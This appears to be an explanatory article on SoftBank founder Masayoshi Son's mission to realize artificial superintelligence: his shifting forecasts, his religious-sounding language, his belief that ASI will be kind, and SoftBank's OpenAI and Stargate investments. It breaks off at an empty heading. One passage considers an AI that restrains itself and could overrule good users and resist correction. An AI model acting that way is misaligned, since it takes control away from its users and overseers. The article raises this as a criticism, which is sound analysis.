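# Masayoshi Son's mission to realize artificial superintelligence, and how to read his language about it

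## Who is Masayoshi Son, and how did superintelligence become his stated purpose?

Masayoshi Son, born in 1957, is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a listed holding company in Tokyo that invests in technology. Since 2024 he has told shareholders that he was born to realize artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means AI far beyond human intelligence. He founded SoftBank in 1981 to distribute packaged software for personal computers, and its main business has changed several times since. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) divides the company's history into six stages. Software came first, together with Yahoo Japan in 1996. Then came broadband and mobile phones in Japan, the American carrier Sprint (which SoftBank bought in 2013 and later merged with T-Mobile), and a large stake in the Chinese internet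 company Alibaba. In 2017 he launched the first of the Vision Funds, which invest in technology companies around the world. The sixth stage is based on Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank bought in 2016 for ¥3.3 trillion and listed in September 2023.

SoftBank Group today mostly owns shares in other companies, including its Japanese telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp. Son therefore asks shareholders to focus on net asset value (NAV), the value of those shareholdings minus net debt, rather than sales and profits. Loan-to-value (LTV) is adjusted net debt divided by the value of the shareholdings, and company policy is to keep it under 25% in normal times. Son's biggest commitments now are to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and to Stargate, an AI data-center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and partners announced in January 2025 with Son as chairman. He makes most of his statements about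 ASI in Japanese at SoftBank's annual shareholder meeting in June. Many of the English quotations in the press come from live interpretation, so the company's own transcripts and his signed letters in its annual reports are more reliable sources for his words.

### From an empty autumn to a mission

Son dates the change in himself to October 2022. In the twelve months to March 2023, SoftBank's Vision Funds business lost ¥5.3 trillion on its investments, and the group as a whole made a net loss of ¥970 billion. At the annual meeting on 21 June 2023 (transcribed in Japanese in SoftBank's *第43回定時株主総会*, 2023), he told shareholders that he had begun to wonder how many years he had left as an entrepreneur and whether he could let it end at this level. He said he felt empty and for some days could not stop crying. He asked himself what he had most wanted to do, and answered that it was to be an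 "architect" who designs the future of humanity. He went back to inventing, as he had done at 19, and said that he now had 630 new inventions, most of which he expected to be duds. He added that some people supposed he was hiding out of shame at the losses, but that he was busy and happy.

Son already said a good deal about superintelligence in that speech, likening it in passing to an all-knowing and all-powerful god, but he did not yet present a mission. He did so a year later, on 21 June 2024, at the shareholder meeting transcribed in SoftBank's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024). He announced that SoftBank's mission was "the evolution of humanity" and that the way to carry it out was to realize ASI. A few slides later, he asked what SoftBank and Masayoshi Son had been born for. He acknowledged that it might sound odd, then said that Masayoshi Son was born to realize ASI and that he now seriously believed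 this.

In English, Fortune (2024) printed "This is what I was born to do, to realize ASI", while Quartz reported that he seriously believed "the reason why Masayoshi Son was born is to make ASI come true". Quartz's wording is closer to the Japanese, in which Son refers to himself by name, as if to a historical figure. Both versions omit the word "now" (今), a small loss, because it shows that he had reached this conviction recently.

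Son also said that he had decided on the mission on 11 June 2023 and kept quiet about it for a year while he worked out whether SoftBank could do it. If that date is right, and only his own word supports it, he had already made up his mind ten days before the 2023 meeting, where he spoke of architecture and inventions. He compared the intervening year to solving a set of simultaneous equations, and said he had solved the hardest one at four o'clock that morning. He did not tell shareholders what that equation was, and he asked them not to press him on why he was now so confident.

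Son's account of the weeping also changed between the two meetings. In 2023, when a shareholder's question led him back to it, he insisted that he had not wept from frustration (悔しくて). He said the feeling was closer to being moved, mixed with impatience about his remaining years and excitement at his ideas. In 2024 he said that he had wept because he was growing old with nothing accomplished, and that he had been frustrated with himself, using the same Japanese word. He now said the crying had lasted two weeks. The change may not mean much, because people do retell their crises and Son had given both reasons in some form in 2023. But the later version leads more naturally into a mission, since in it a man who has accomplished nothing finds what he was born to do. SoftBank's net asset value also rose from ¥14 trillion to ¥34 trillion between the two meetings, which Son attributed to Arm.

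### A platform, and another decade in charge

Son gave the mission a commercial goal in a letter dated 27 June 2025, published in SoftBank's annual report. He wrote that he wanted to be able to say in ten years that SoftBank had become "the world's No.1 ASI platform provider". By a platform provider he means a company that is at the core of an industry and whose returns grow as it gets larger, and his examples are Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. SoftBank was to reach this goal through Arm and OpenAI. He said he had never declared this ambition before.

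Aiming for first place in an industry is a real change from 2024, because only one company can achieve it. Son had said in 2024 that SoftBank need not realize ASI alone, and that it would be enough if comrades who shared the aim reached the goal.

Son's letter of 24 June 2026, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), keeps the commercial aim and extends his own part in it. As a 19-year-old student, he had drawn up a 50-year plan for his life: make his name in his twenties, build a war chest in his thirties, take on major challenges in his forties, achieve his vision in his fifties, and hand the business to a successor in his sixties. At 68 he changed the last part, saying he would stay for another 10 or 15 years and devote his seventies to "bringing ASI to life". Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) reported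 the same announcement from that day's meeting and noted that he had earlier meant to hand over before turning 70. Son had already written in *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution* (2023) that he was enjoying the work too much to give up control. The 2026 letter adds the mission itself as a reason to stay and lists what SoftBank must hold to carry it out: AI models, chips, data centers with their power supply, and robots.

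In his most recent notable remark on the subject, made in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, Son warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries must build trust in order to control it (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*). Bloomberg, on whose report Constantin drew, called this uncharacteristic. The tone may be, but Son had raised similar concerns before. In his 2023 letter, he warned that abuse of unconstrained AI could be devastating and called for rules against it, though he also warned against too many rules. At the 2024 meeting, he said that a few people with nuclear weapons frightened him more than ASI did. In each case, he is mainly worried about what people might do with AI.

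### A new mission or an old belief?

In the June 2025 letter, Son also gives a different account of how this began. In January 1975, when he was 17 and living in San Francisco, he saw a magazine photograph of a microcomputer chip, which looked to him like the plan of a futuristic city. His finger trembled, he could not stop crying, and he felt that he was watching humanity begin to create something more intelligent than itself. He cut the picture out, carried it in a folder and slept with it under his pillow. He wrote that he was certain from that moment that an intelligence beyond the human would come, and that this belief "has never wavered". He described it as the foundation of SoftBank and ASI as the company's brightest goal.

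In 2024 Son describes the mission as something he discovered in his sixties, when he thought he had achieved nothing, but by his 2025 account it is half a century old. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since someone can be sure for decades that machines will overtake people and decide only late in life to make it happen himself. Son's 2023 letter even suggests a middle version, where he writes that he came to "re-realize" his greatest ambition. But in the 2025 letter he claims that he had also committed back then to playing a part in the field. He puts ASI first among the company's goals, a claim we can compare with the goals SoftBank announced at the time.

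The best test is the Next 30-Year Vision, which Son presented to shareholders on 25 June 2010, for SoftBank's thirtieth anniversary, to state the company's deepest purposes. The slides, *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010), open with the company's philosophy, "Happiness for everyone" through the Information Revolution. Son then asks what the saddest thing in life is, and the answers are death, loneliness and despair. SoftBank also keeps an English text of the vision on its website. Although it has been edited since 2010 (it uses Twitter's new name), it is much fuller than the slides.

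This text largely supports Son's account of his belief. He predicted "brain computers" that would gather knowledge and program themselves, and he used the word "super-intelligence". He calculated that by 2018 a single chip would hold more transistors than the human cerebrum has cells, which he put at 30 billion, and said he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier with the same result. He also wanted such machines to have kindness and love, and he still held a similar view in 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence without compassion could not be trusted. He does not mention the photograph, but that proves little, because a speech on corporate strategy can easily leave out a memory from the speaker's youth.

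The text gives much less support to his account of the goal. He expected people to take brain computers for granted 300 years later, and a Quartz article on the same presentation quotes him giving that horizon for robots with brain-like computers. For the thirty years he actually planned for, he offered a handset able to store 500 billion songs, a group of 5,000 allied companies, and a place among the world's ten most valuable companies. When a shareholder asked in June 2023 whether that last target was still realistic, Son replied that since the previous October even the top ten had come to seem a paltry goal to him. It is hard to believe that someone whose main aim had been fixed since 1975 would answer that way.

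The 2026 letter makes the change look smaller with the claim that the brain computer of 2010 "is precisely what is now called ASI". That is a fair enough description, since both are machines that learn by themselves and can control robots, but the letter omits the 300 years. The record suggests that Son has long believed in machines cleverer than people, but decided no earlier than 2022 or 2023 to make their arrival the purpose of the company and of his life.

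### What he means by ASI

Son defines ASI by contrast with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. In the 2024 speech he put AGI at one to ten times human level, where one is an ordinary person and ten is a genius. He saw little point in aiming for AGI, because a machine within the human range would give people no reason to change how they live. He said ASI would arise when many AGIs link up like the nerve cells of a brain, and that it would be 10,000 times as clever as any genius, which he distinguished from doing the work of 10,000 people.

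Son told the meeting that hardly anyone had defined ASI by a multiple, that he had chosen 10,000 himself, and that people would not find it on Wikipedia. He said a hundred times would do as well, since a genius could not compete with either. The Japan Times (2017) reported an earlier version of the figure, his prediction in Barcelona that a chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within three decades. In 2023 he had given the multiple a technical basis of sorts, saying he had worked it out from Arm's plans for future chips.

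A shareholder asked in a written question to the 2024 meeting, included in SoftBank's *第44回定時株主総会*, for the logic behind the 10,000 figure and pointed out that computers already exceed it in calculating speed. Son did not address the question at the meeting.

A multiple of intelligence only makes sense on a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Weight and speed have such scales, but intelligence tests do not provide one. An IQ score states how far a person stands from the average of a population, which is set at 100 with, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15 points. Someone who scores 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and a score of 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. Other things can be counted, such as operations per second, transistors, copies of a system running in parallel, hours needed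 for a given job, or errors per thousand attempts. Each gives a legitimate but different multiple. Son's own 2010 text illustrates the gap between such counts and intelligence. In it, he predicted that chips would outnumber brain cells 100,000 to one within thirty years, but he placed the brain computer much further in the future.

If 100 and 10,000 mean the same thing, the definition reduces to the claim that no human can compete with the machine at any mental task, which is clear and could be tested task by task. But Son sometimes relies on the number. In the same 2024 speech, he said that ASI could cut traffic accidents to one ten-thousandth, and that an intelligence of 10,000 might have saved his father, who had died of cancer the year before, where an intelligence of one could not. He is treating a multiple of intelligence as a multiple of results, which the definition does not justify.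 More thinking can solve some problems, but others depend on experiments, materials or other people's consent.

### How the date moved

On 1 June 2026 Son told the American broadcaster CNBC that superintelligence was coming "in the next two years". According to Quartz (2026), he said this because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and engineers at the company had told him that one model was designing a future model. He argued that once every model produces the next, human engineers will no longer keep up, and the result will be "exponentially smarter than all of us". OpenAI declined to discuss unreleased models but pointed to the ways it already uses AI in development. In February it had described GPT-5.3-Codex as instrumental in creating itself, because its engineers had used early versions to diagnose training runs and evaluate tests. That is much less than a model designing its successor,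 and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic wrote at about the same time that it had not reached fully autonomous design. Son's evidence is therefore hearsay, though it comes from people in a position to know, at a company in which SoftBank is one of the largest investors.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | By when |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 (SoftBank) | Self-programming "brain computers" that people take for granted | Within 300 years |
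| February 2017 (The Japan Times) | Computers more intelligent than humans; a chip with an IQ of 10,000 | Within three decades |
| June 2023 (SoftBank) | AI overtakes humans | Within ten years |
| June 2023 (SoftBank) | At least 10,000 times the sum of all human intelligence | Within a few decades |
| June 2024 (SoftBank) | AGI, one to ten times human level | Three to five years |
| June 2024 (SoftBank) | ASI, 10,000 times any genius | About ten years |
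| June 2025 (SoftBank) | Intelligence beyond the human brain, with no multiple | "On the verge of becoming reality" |
| 1 June 2026 (Quartz) | Superintelligence, with no multiple | Two years |
| 24 June 2026 (Son) | AI that far surpasses human intelligence, with no multiple | No date |

Son's predicted dates come closer, but what he is predicting also changes. In 2023 he measured superintelligence against the sum of all human intelligence, and he gave the world's population as eight billion. Taken literally, 10,000 times that sum is the intelligence of 80 trillion people. In 2024 the standard was 10,000 times a genius, and since a genius counts as ten on his scale, that equals 100,000 ordinary people. The standard had dropped by a factor of 800 million in the same year that the wait shrank from decades to one decade. Son surely never did this calculation, and he should not be held to it.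 Still, because the standard changed, the shorter wait is not evidence that he thought progress had sped up. In 2026 he gave CNBC no standard beyond "all of us". In July, Fortune (2026) quoted him describing the economy of 2040 as "the world of superintelligence", which is compatible with an arrival in 2028 but does not help establish a date.

Son explained the shorter wait to CNBC by saying that he had privately thought four years when he said ten in 2024. A Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“超级智能”两年内到来？* (2026), adds that he held back because people would have been shocked.

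The 2024 transcript makes this hard to accept. Son said there that ASI would come in around ten years and that he believed it from the bottom of his heart (心底). In the same speech he admitted that he had been saying "within ten years" for AGI in public out of modesty, and that he really expected it sooner, but he did not correct his date for ASI. A private date of 2028 for ASI would also fall in the middle of the period he gave for AGI, 2027 to 2029, although in his account AGI comes first and then gives rise to ASI. Nobody can check what he thought in private, and he may have understated one forecast while admitting that he had understated another. Four years from June 2024 and two years from June 2026 are the same date, so if his recollection is right, his real forecast has not moved.

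## Is Son's language about superintelligence religious?

Son's speeches refer to a god, a calling and a promise of rescue from suffering, but a few religious words prove little, particularly in translation. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offers a firmer test in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others, and found the same pattern in both. The writers divide the world into opposing sides, good against evil in the old texts and mind against body, or knowledge against ignorance, in the new ones. They feel alienated from the world as it is and expect a wholly different one to replace it. They think that God, or evolution in the new books, guarantees this change. They also expect people to enter the new world in purified bodies, which for Moravec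 and Kurzweil means moving human minds into computers, where they need never die. Geraci argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and the others had adopted a religious way of thinking, whatever they believed about God.

Geraci drew his test from Western scriptures, but Son speaks Japanese to a mostly Japanese audience, so the connotations of his original wording also matter.

### The all-knowing, all-powerful god of 2023

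Son referred to a god in his speech of 21 June 2023, according to SoftBank's published transcript, while explaining how a superintelligence would act on the physical world. He said it would design robots that would build more robots, some with a hundred legs, some that fly or swim, all connected to it. The superintelligence would supply the knowledge and the robots the power to act. Together, he said, they would be what people have long called the omniscient and omnipotent god (全知全能の神), in a world that evolves and multiplies by itself.

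This is the standard Japanese phrase for an almighty God, so the translation is reliable. But Son introduces it with "as people have always said" (昔から言いますね), as one might a proverb, and uses it to sum up a point about engineering. His god does not create the world, judge anyone or hear prayers. Two slides later, he describes it as an "all-knowing, all-powerful machine" (全知全能マシン) that solves problems on humanity's behalf. He can also use the word "god" casually. According to SoftBank's record of the 2024 meeting, he said that if god gave him another chance but let him buy only one company, Arm or Nvidia, he would choose Arm without a second's hesitation.

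The rest of the 2023 passage is better evidence for a religious reading. Son said that one could speak of the birth of a life form far beyond humanity, a "super-humanity" (超人類), and that it was almost here. He said there would soon be an *arigatai* being that protects people from disease and disaster. The adjective is weak evidence, since it can describe anything from a merciful Buddha to a helpful neighbour, but the benefits he promised are more striking. People would no longer have to weep or suffer needlessly, or sweat at hard and dangerous work. Food, clothing, housing and energy would cost almost nothing, and people would take what they need as animals take fruit from a tree. The Bible describes much the same troubles and their end. In Genesis, God expels Adam from a garden of fruit to earn his bread by sweat, and near the end of Revelation there is a world without tears or pain.

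He also thinks the new world is close and more or less certain. In 2024 he told shareholders that the next ten years were the turning point in 200,000 years of human history, and that they shouldn't be wondering what to eat tomorrow. He said that human geniuses had so far driven evolution by stimulating one another, but that AGIs would soon take their place and nothing would stop the acceleration. This closely resembles what Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil, where evolution has the role that God has in scripture.

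So Son's picture of the future passes this part of the test, but the resemblance does not show where he got it. Socialists and engineers have promised an end to toil since the nineteenth century, and nothing in either speech suggests that Son had the Bible in mind. He also says that ASI will need chips, data centers, partners and enormous sums of money, so people have to build it.

Dualism and alienation are much harder to find. Son scorns doubters, but he treats them as slow rather than wicked. In 2023 he said that intellectuals who saw limits to AI were only announcing the limits of their own intelligence, and a year later he advised a 22-year-old to ignore half-baked experts. He also does not regard the body as something to escape. He boasted in 2024 of out-driving younger colleagues at golf, and in 2026 he mentioned playing table tennis with them, according to the transcript quoted in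 Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. His crisis of October 2022 was about what he had failed to achieve, and he did not blame the world for it. He comes closest to alienation in the 2024 speech, where he calls human history a record of overwhelming suffering and hopes that ASI might save people from such despair.

### His father's death, and his own

That hope comes from the most personal part of the speech. Son asked why anyone would want such an intelligence, and answered by talking about his family. He said he wept every day after his father died of cancer, and that his mother later had a stroke. He wanted people to stop dying of cancer, and then went on to road accidents, meteorites, the next ice age, earthquakes and pandemics.

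The death of Son's father cannot easily explain how the mission began. By Son's own account, his father died in 2023, and the crisis came earlier, in October 2022. His father's illness may have been on his mind then, but he did not mention his father when he described the crisis to shareholders in June 2023. He talked about Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, who knew he had cancer and was still working on the next iPhone in the last week of his life. Son had also been interested in death as a problem for SoftBank since at least 2010, when he put it on his list of life's saddest things. It seems more likely that the bereavement gave him a reason for the mission that he felt strongly and that anyone in the hall could understand.

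The clearest difference between Son and the writers Geraci studied is that they expect machines to save them from death, while Son mostly expects machines to cure diseases. He doesn't promise that death will end, and he makes no claim to personal immortality in either speech. He said in 2024 that people are born crying and die crying, and that it would be better if they could be happy in between. The longest life he offered anyone was about 200 years, to the 22-year-old, and he attributed it to progress in medicine. In 2023 he said that if he died while still drawing his picture of humanity's future, he would have been doing the most exciting thing he could. Three years later, when he put off retirement, he promised to "stay healthy as long as I can", according to the Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026).

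### A teacher, and a word for resolve

Son also does not ask anyone to worship ASI. He expects each person to have several of them, for health, investing, sport and hobbies. In 2024 he described these as partners, mentors, friends and *shishō* (師匠), masters who teach a craft, and said people should not think of them as subordinates. So he ranks ASI above a tool and in some ways above its user, but a pupil may argue with a master, and Son plainly enjoys arguing. He told the 2023 meeting about a debate he had with ChatGPT in the middle of the night, after it called one of his ideas unrealistic. He answered its objections more than ten times until it responded that the idea was feasible, then celebrated having beaten it.

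The reverence in the hall is for Son himself. One shareholder said in 2024 that meeting him had brought tears, and asked whom he looked up to as a lifelong master. Son named Tadashi Sasaki, a former vice-president of Sharp who had helped him when he was a student, and Den Fujita of McDonald's in Japan, followed by Jobs, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates, none of whom is a religious teacher.

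His vocabulary of purpose is also more ethical than religious. Besides mission (使命), he uses *kokorozashi* (志), a resolve to do something worthwhile with one's life or work, which Japanese companies use freely about themselves. He describes SoftBank's partners as comrades who share a *kokorozashi*, and he complained that developing self-driving cars merely to need fewer drivers showed a low *kokorozashi*. Even "born to realize ASI", which sounds like a prophet's calling in English, fits this vocabulary, because in the same remarks he asks what SoftBank was born for. He chose the Greek philosophers as his example of people who asked what happiness and humanity are.

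### "Blasphemy" and "spitting upward"

The quotation that makes Son sound most religious in English may owe much to translation. At the annual meeting on 24 June 2026, he said that calling AI a bubble was either blasphemy or an insult, depending on the report. Both words come from Reuters. AsiaOne's copy has "an insult to AI" in the first sentence and "I think it's blasphemy against AI" in the quotation that follows. DealStreetAsia's copy, *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026), uses "insult" both times. The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026) says Son used "blasphemy" on an earlier occasion, which could be a misunderstanding of the two versions.

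The transcript that Constellation Research quotes also has "an insult of AI", and its next words, about AI's potential being unlocked, match Reuters exactly. Both probably go back to the same live interpreter, in which case they are only one source for the word "insult".

None of these reports gives the Japanese word. The best clue is a Chinese report, 每经网's *孙正义，重磅演讲！* (2026), which quotes the news outlet Jiemian as saying that Son called talk of a bubble 亵渎, meaning blasphemy or desecration. This report appeared more than two hours before AsiaOne's, so it is unlikely to be a translation of AsiaOne's version. If the Chinese reporter had heard or read 侮辱 (*bujoku*), the ordinary Japanese word for an insult, there would have been no reason to change it, because Chinese has the same word in the same characters. The Japanese counterpart of 亵渎 is 冒涜 (*bōtoku*), which an interpreter could well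 render as either "blasphemy" or "insult". Son therefore probably said *bōtoku*, and the recording that SoftBank promised on its page for *The 46th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) could show whether he did.

If he did say *bōtoku*, "insult" is a little weak as a translation and "blasphemy" is much too strong. Japanese speakers use the word about gods, but also about art, the dead, or food that somebody has spoiled. It means that something deserves respect and has not received it, so "an affront to AI" would be close. That is still an odd thing to say about a technology one has invested heavily in, but it doesn't imply that the technology is divine.

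Three weeks later, on 14 July 2026, Son told executives in Tokyo that "those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). The puzzling English almost certainly translates a common Japanese idiom, to spit at heaven (天に唾する), which describes someone whose attack on others ends up hurting himself, as spit aimed at the sky falls back on his face. This fits Son's previous sentence, which says that people who refuse to evolve are closing down their own world. The image goes back to a Buddhist text, the *Sutra of Forty-Two Sections*, which compares a wicked man who harms a sage to someone spitting at the sky. Few Japanese speakers think of the sutra when they use the idiom, just as few English speakers think of the Book of Daniel when they say "the writing on the wall".

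### Will a greater intelligence be kind?

Son's belief that a far greater intelligence will also be good to people is closer to faith than any of this vocabulary is. At the 2024 meeting, a shareholder asked whether ASI could rid the world of war, and Son thought it could. He said that many people feared AI would destroy humanity, but he expected the opposite, because something so much cleverer would use its intelligence for harmony and human happiness and would protect people from harm.

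Another shareholder had just asked whether ASI could have a *kokorozashi* of its own, and Son's reply is the closest he comes to an argument. He said that emotion is part of intellectual activity, and that dogs and cats have emotions, which arise as their brain cells connect and disconnect. He reasoned that ASI will have far more such connections, so it will inevitably have feelings and consciousness, and that feelings, taken far enough, rise into *kokorozashi* and compassion (慈愛). He added that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, was already beginning to show something like emotion, and that Altman had a similar impression.

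Even if a superintelligence had feelings, it would not follow that it would be compassionate. Anger and envy are feelings too, and Son gives no reason why more intelligence should favour compassion over them. His own example of a cat is awkward for his argument, since a cat has emotions and will play with a mouse before killing it.

A more general objection, which does not depend on feelings, is that intelligence and final goals are independent, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at working out how to reach a goal, and such skill can serve almost any goal, including a trivial or cruel one. A machine might understand perfectly what people value and still not care about it. Some philosophers disagree. Socrates, in Plato's dialogues, holds that nobody who really knows what is good does wrong, and some modern philosophers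 think that a fully rational being would be motivated by moral truths. If they are right, Son's optimism has some basis, but he would need to argue for that view, and in these speeches he takes it for granted.

Son gave a better answer a year earlier, at the 2023 meeting. A shareholder enjoyed the talk of super-humanity but worried about a war between machines and people, as in *The Terminator*. Son accepted that the risk was real and said it was why AI needed rules. He added that a few percent of people in any age are bad, and that they will misuse AI if it remains a mere tool. He therefore argued that AI should learn to restrain itself, and that engineers should give it reason (理性) as well as intelligence (知性). He said this was possible, and that many of his own patents, going back to SoftBank's robot Pepper, concerned "emotion engines" for this purpose.

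In this version, good aims do not come with intelligence and someone has to supply them, which largely concedes Bostrom's point. Son's example supports that point too. He took ChatGPT's refusal to answer improper questions and its neutrality on politics as a sign of reason. But OpenAI trains its models to behave that way, so the restraint he admired came from the company's choices about what the model should refuse. The machine Son proposes could also overrule good users as well as bad ones, and people may find it hard to correct if its reason turns out to be faulty.

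The rules Son has in mind are mostly for users. In the same session he compared them to speed limits, red lights and the ban on drunk driving, which make cars safe without abolishing them, and he noted that the societies that adopted the car early grew richer. He said superintelligence could be more frightening than the atomic bomb in the wrong hands. The traffic comparison works well for misuse, but it is less useful for addressing the shareholder's worry about *The Terminator*, because traffic laws don't deal with cars that act on goals of their own.

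Son's Kyoto warning of October 2026, like these 2023 remarks, was about superintelligence falling into the wrong hands. It is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2024. If kindness grew with intelligence, a superintelligence would refuse to serve the wrong people, and countries would have little need to build trust in order to control it. His 2025 remark about compassion and trust also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence might lack compassion. He does not say in either the 2023 or the 2024 speech how anyone could check for compassion before relying on the machine.

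## How much money has followed, and what is Stargate?

By October 2026, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owned about 13% of it. Stargate's headline figure is $500 billion, but SoftBank never planned to pay most of that itself, so the OpenAI stake is a better measure of what Son has risked on ASI.

### The OpenAI stake

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024, three months after Son announced his mission, and had put in $2.2 billion by the following March. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), dated 1 April in Japan, reports an agreement to invest up to $40 billion more, of which SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion to co-investors. The deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank said it was investing mainly because it considered OpenAI the partner closest to AGI, "a key milestone on the path to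 ASI", and because it wanted OpenAI's growth to raise SoftBank's own net asset value.

The size of SoftBank's second payment depended on whether OpenAI replaced the unusual rules its for-profit arm used to divide profits among investors. If OpenAI did so by the end of 2025 (or early 2026 in some circumstances), the payment would be up to $30 billion. Otherwise it would be $10 billion. After the change, SoftBank would also hold shares with a "1x liquidation preference", which normally means that the holder gets its money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. These terms are fairly cautious, in contrast to the way Son was talking to shareholders about his destiny.

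OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and SoftBank made the second payment on 26 December. According to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank invested $7.5 billion of its own money in April and $22.5 billion in December. Co-investors contributed $11 billion, slightly more than planned.

Two months later SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $730 billion. Son said in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) that the money would speed up OpenAI's research "while advancing our own ASI strategy". SoftBank confirmed the first two of the three payments in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Two news reports cover the third: the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円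 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), on SoftBank's November results, and Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026), from Dow Jones.

| When SoftBank paid | Amount | OpenAI's valuation before the new money | SoftBank's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | Not stated | Not stated |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion | Not stated |
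| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion | About 11% |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion | Not stated |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion | Not stated |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion | About 13% |

These payments add up to $62.2 billion, $2.4 billion less than SoftBank's own total. The gap dates from before the 2026 round. SoftBank put its investment up to then at $34.6 billion, but the earlier payments add up to $32.2 billion. SoftBank may have also bought shares from employees or other existing holders, but it hasn't explained the difference in its announcements of these rounds.

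On 30 September 2026 SoftBank valued its stake in OpenAI at $99.6 billion. It had paid $54.6 billion by then, for a paper gain of $45 billion, nearly all of it on money invested before 2026. SoftBank's first $34.6 billion bought about 11% of OpenAI, but the next $30 billion added only about two percentage points, because OpenAI's valuation had nearly tripled and other investors' money diluted the existing shares.

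### Stargate and its $500 billion

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Son, Altman and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX were the first shareholders. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman.

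SoftBank's responsibility for Stargate's finances means it has to raise the money, but much of it can come from others. SoftBank Group told investors in *Toward the ASI Era*, a chapter of its 2025 report, that each project should get its own financing, with outside investors, on top of Stargate's equity. SoftBank's contribution would therefore be "limited relative to the total project scale".

In project financing, a separate company usually owns each site and borrows against the site's future income. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, lenders provide $8 billion, and SoftBank provides half of the remaining $2 billion. SoftBank then pays $1 billion, a tenth of the cost. These proportions are invented, but if they held for the whole $500 billion, SoftBank would pay $50 billion, less than it has already put into OpenAI.

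Lenders will accept such an arrangement only if they trust the tenant to pay rent for many years, and at Stargate the tenant is OpenAI. So if OpenAI's business disappointed, SoftBank could lose money on both its OpenAI shares and its data centers.

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for sites that SoftBank is not developing. In September 2025, it said that the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running on Oracle's cloud service. It announced five more sites, which brought the planned total to nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. (A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) SoftBank was developing only two of the five, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, and OpenAI expected them to reach 1.5 gigawatts between them. Most of the planned capacity had yet to be built. Because Oracle was OpenAI's partner for most of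 the capacity, the $500 billion is a poor guide to SoftBank's spending.

### Ohio, France and $3.7 billion of equipment

Separately from Stargate, SoftBank plans a further 10 gigawatts in Ohio and 5 gigawatts in France. The Ohio plan is for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, not the Stargate site in Lordstown.

Projects of this size need their own power supply, and SoftBank began ordering equipment early. 日本時事新聞 reports that a subsidiary, Silver Bands 7, signed contracts for generating equipment for American data centers, including PORTS-Pike, and for factory capacity to make it. The subsidiary had paid suppliers $9.48 billion by the end of September 2026. Then the projects' requirements changed, and SoftBank booked a loss of $3.73 billion. Of this, $2.85 billion was advance payments it could not recover, and the rest was the cost of changing or settling contracts. In return,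 the suppliers agreed to conditional discounts of up to $2.1 billion on purchases over the next ten years. SoftBank has not counted these as an asset because the amount is uncertain.

SoftBank told investors the loss was unrelated to PORTS-Pike, so it must come from other American projects, which may include Stargate sites. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment in a young industry, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

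This is the clearest case so far of SoftBank losing money by hurrying. The loss is weak evidence of Son's convictions, though. Expecting superintelligence within two years is a reason to pay for generators before settling the building plans, but many companies without that belief were also competing for generators. The loss contributed to SoftBank's net loss of ¥1.115 trillion for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Morningstar reports that SoftBank then signalled it would moderate its AI investments.

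### Where the money came from

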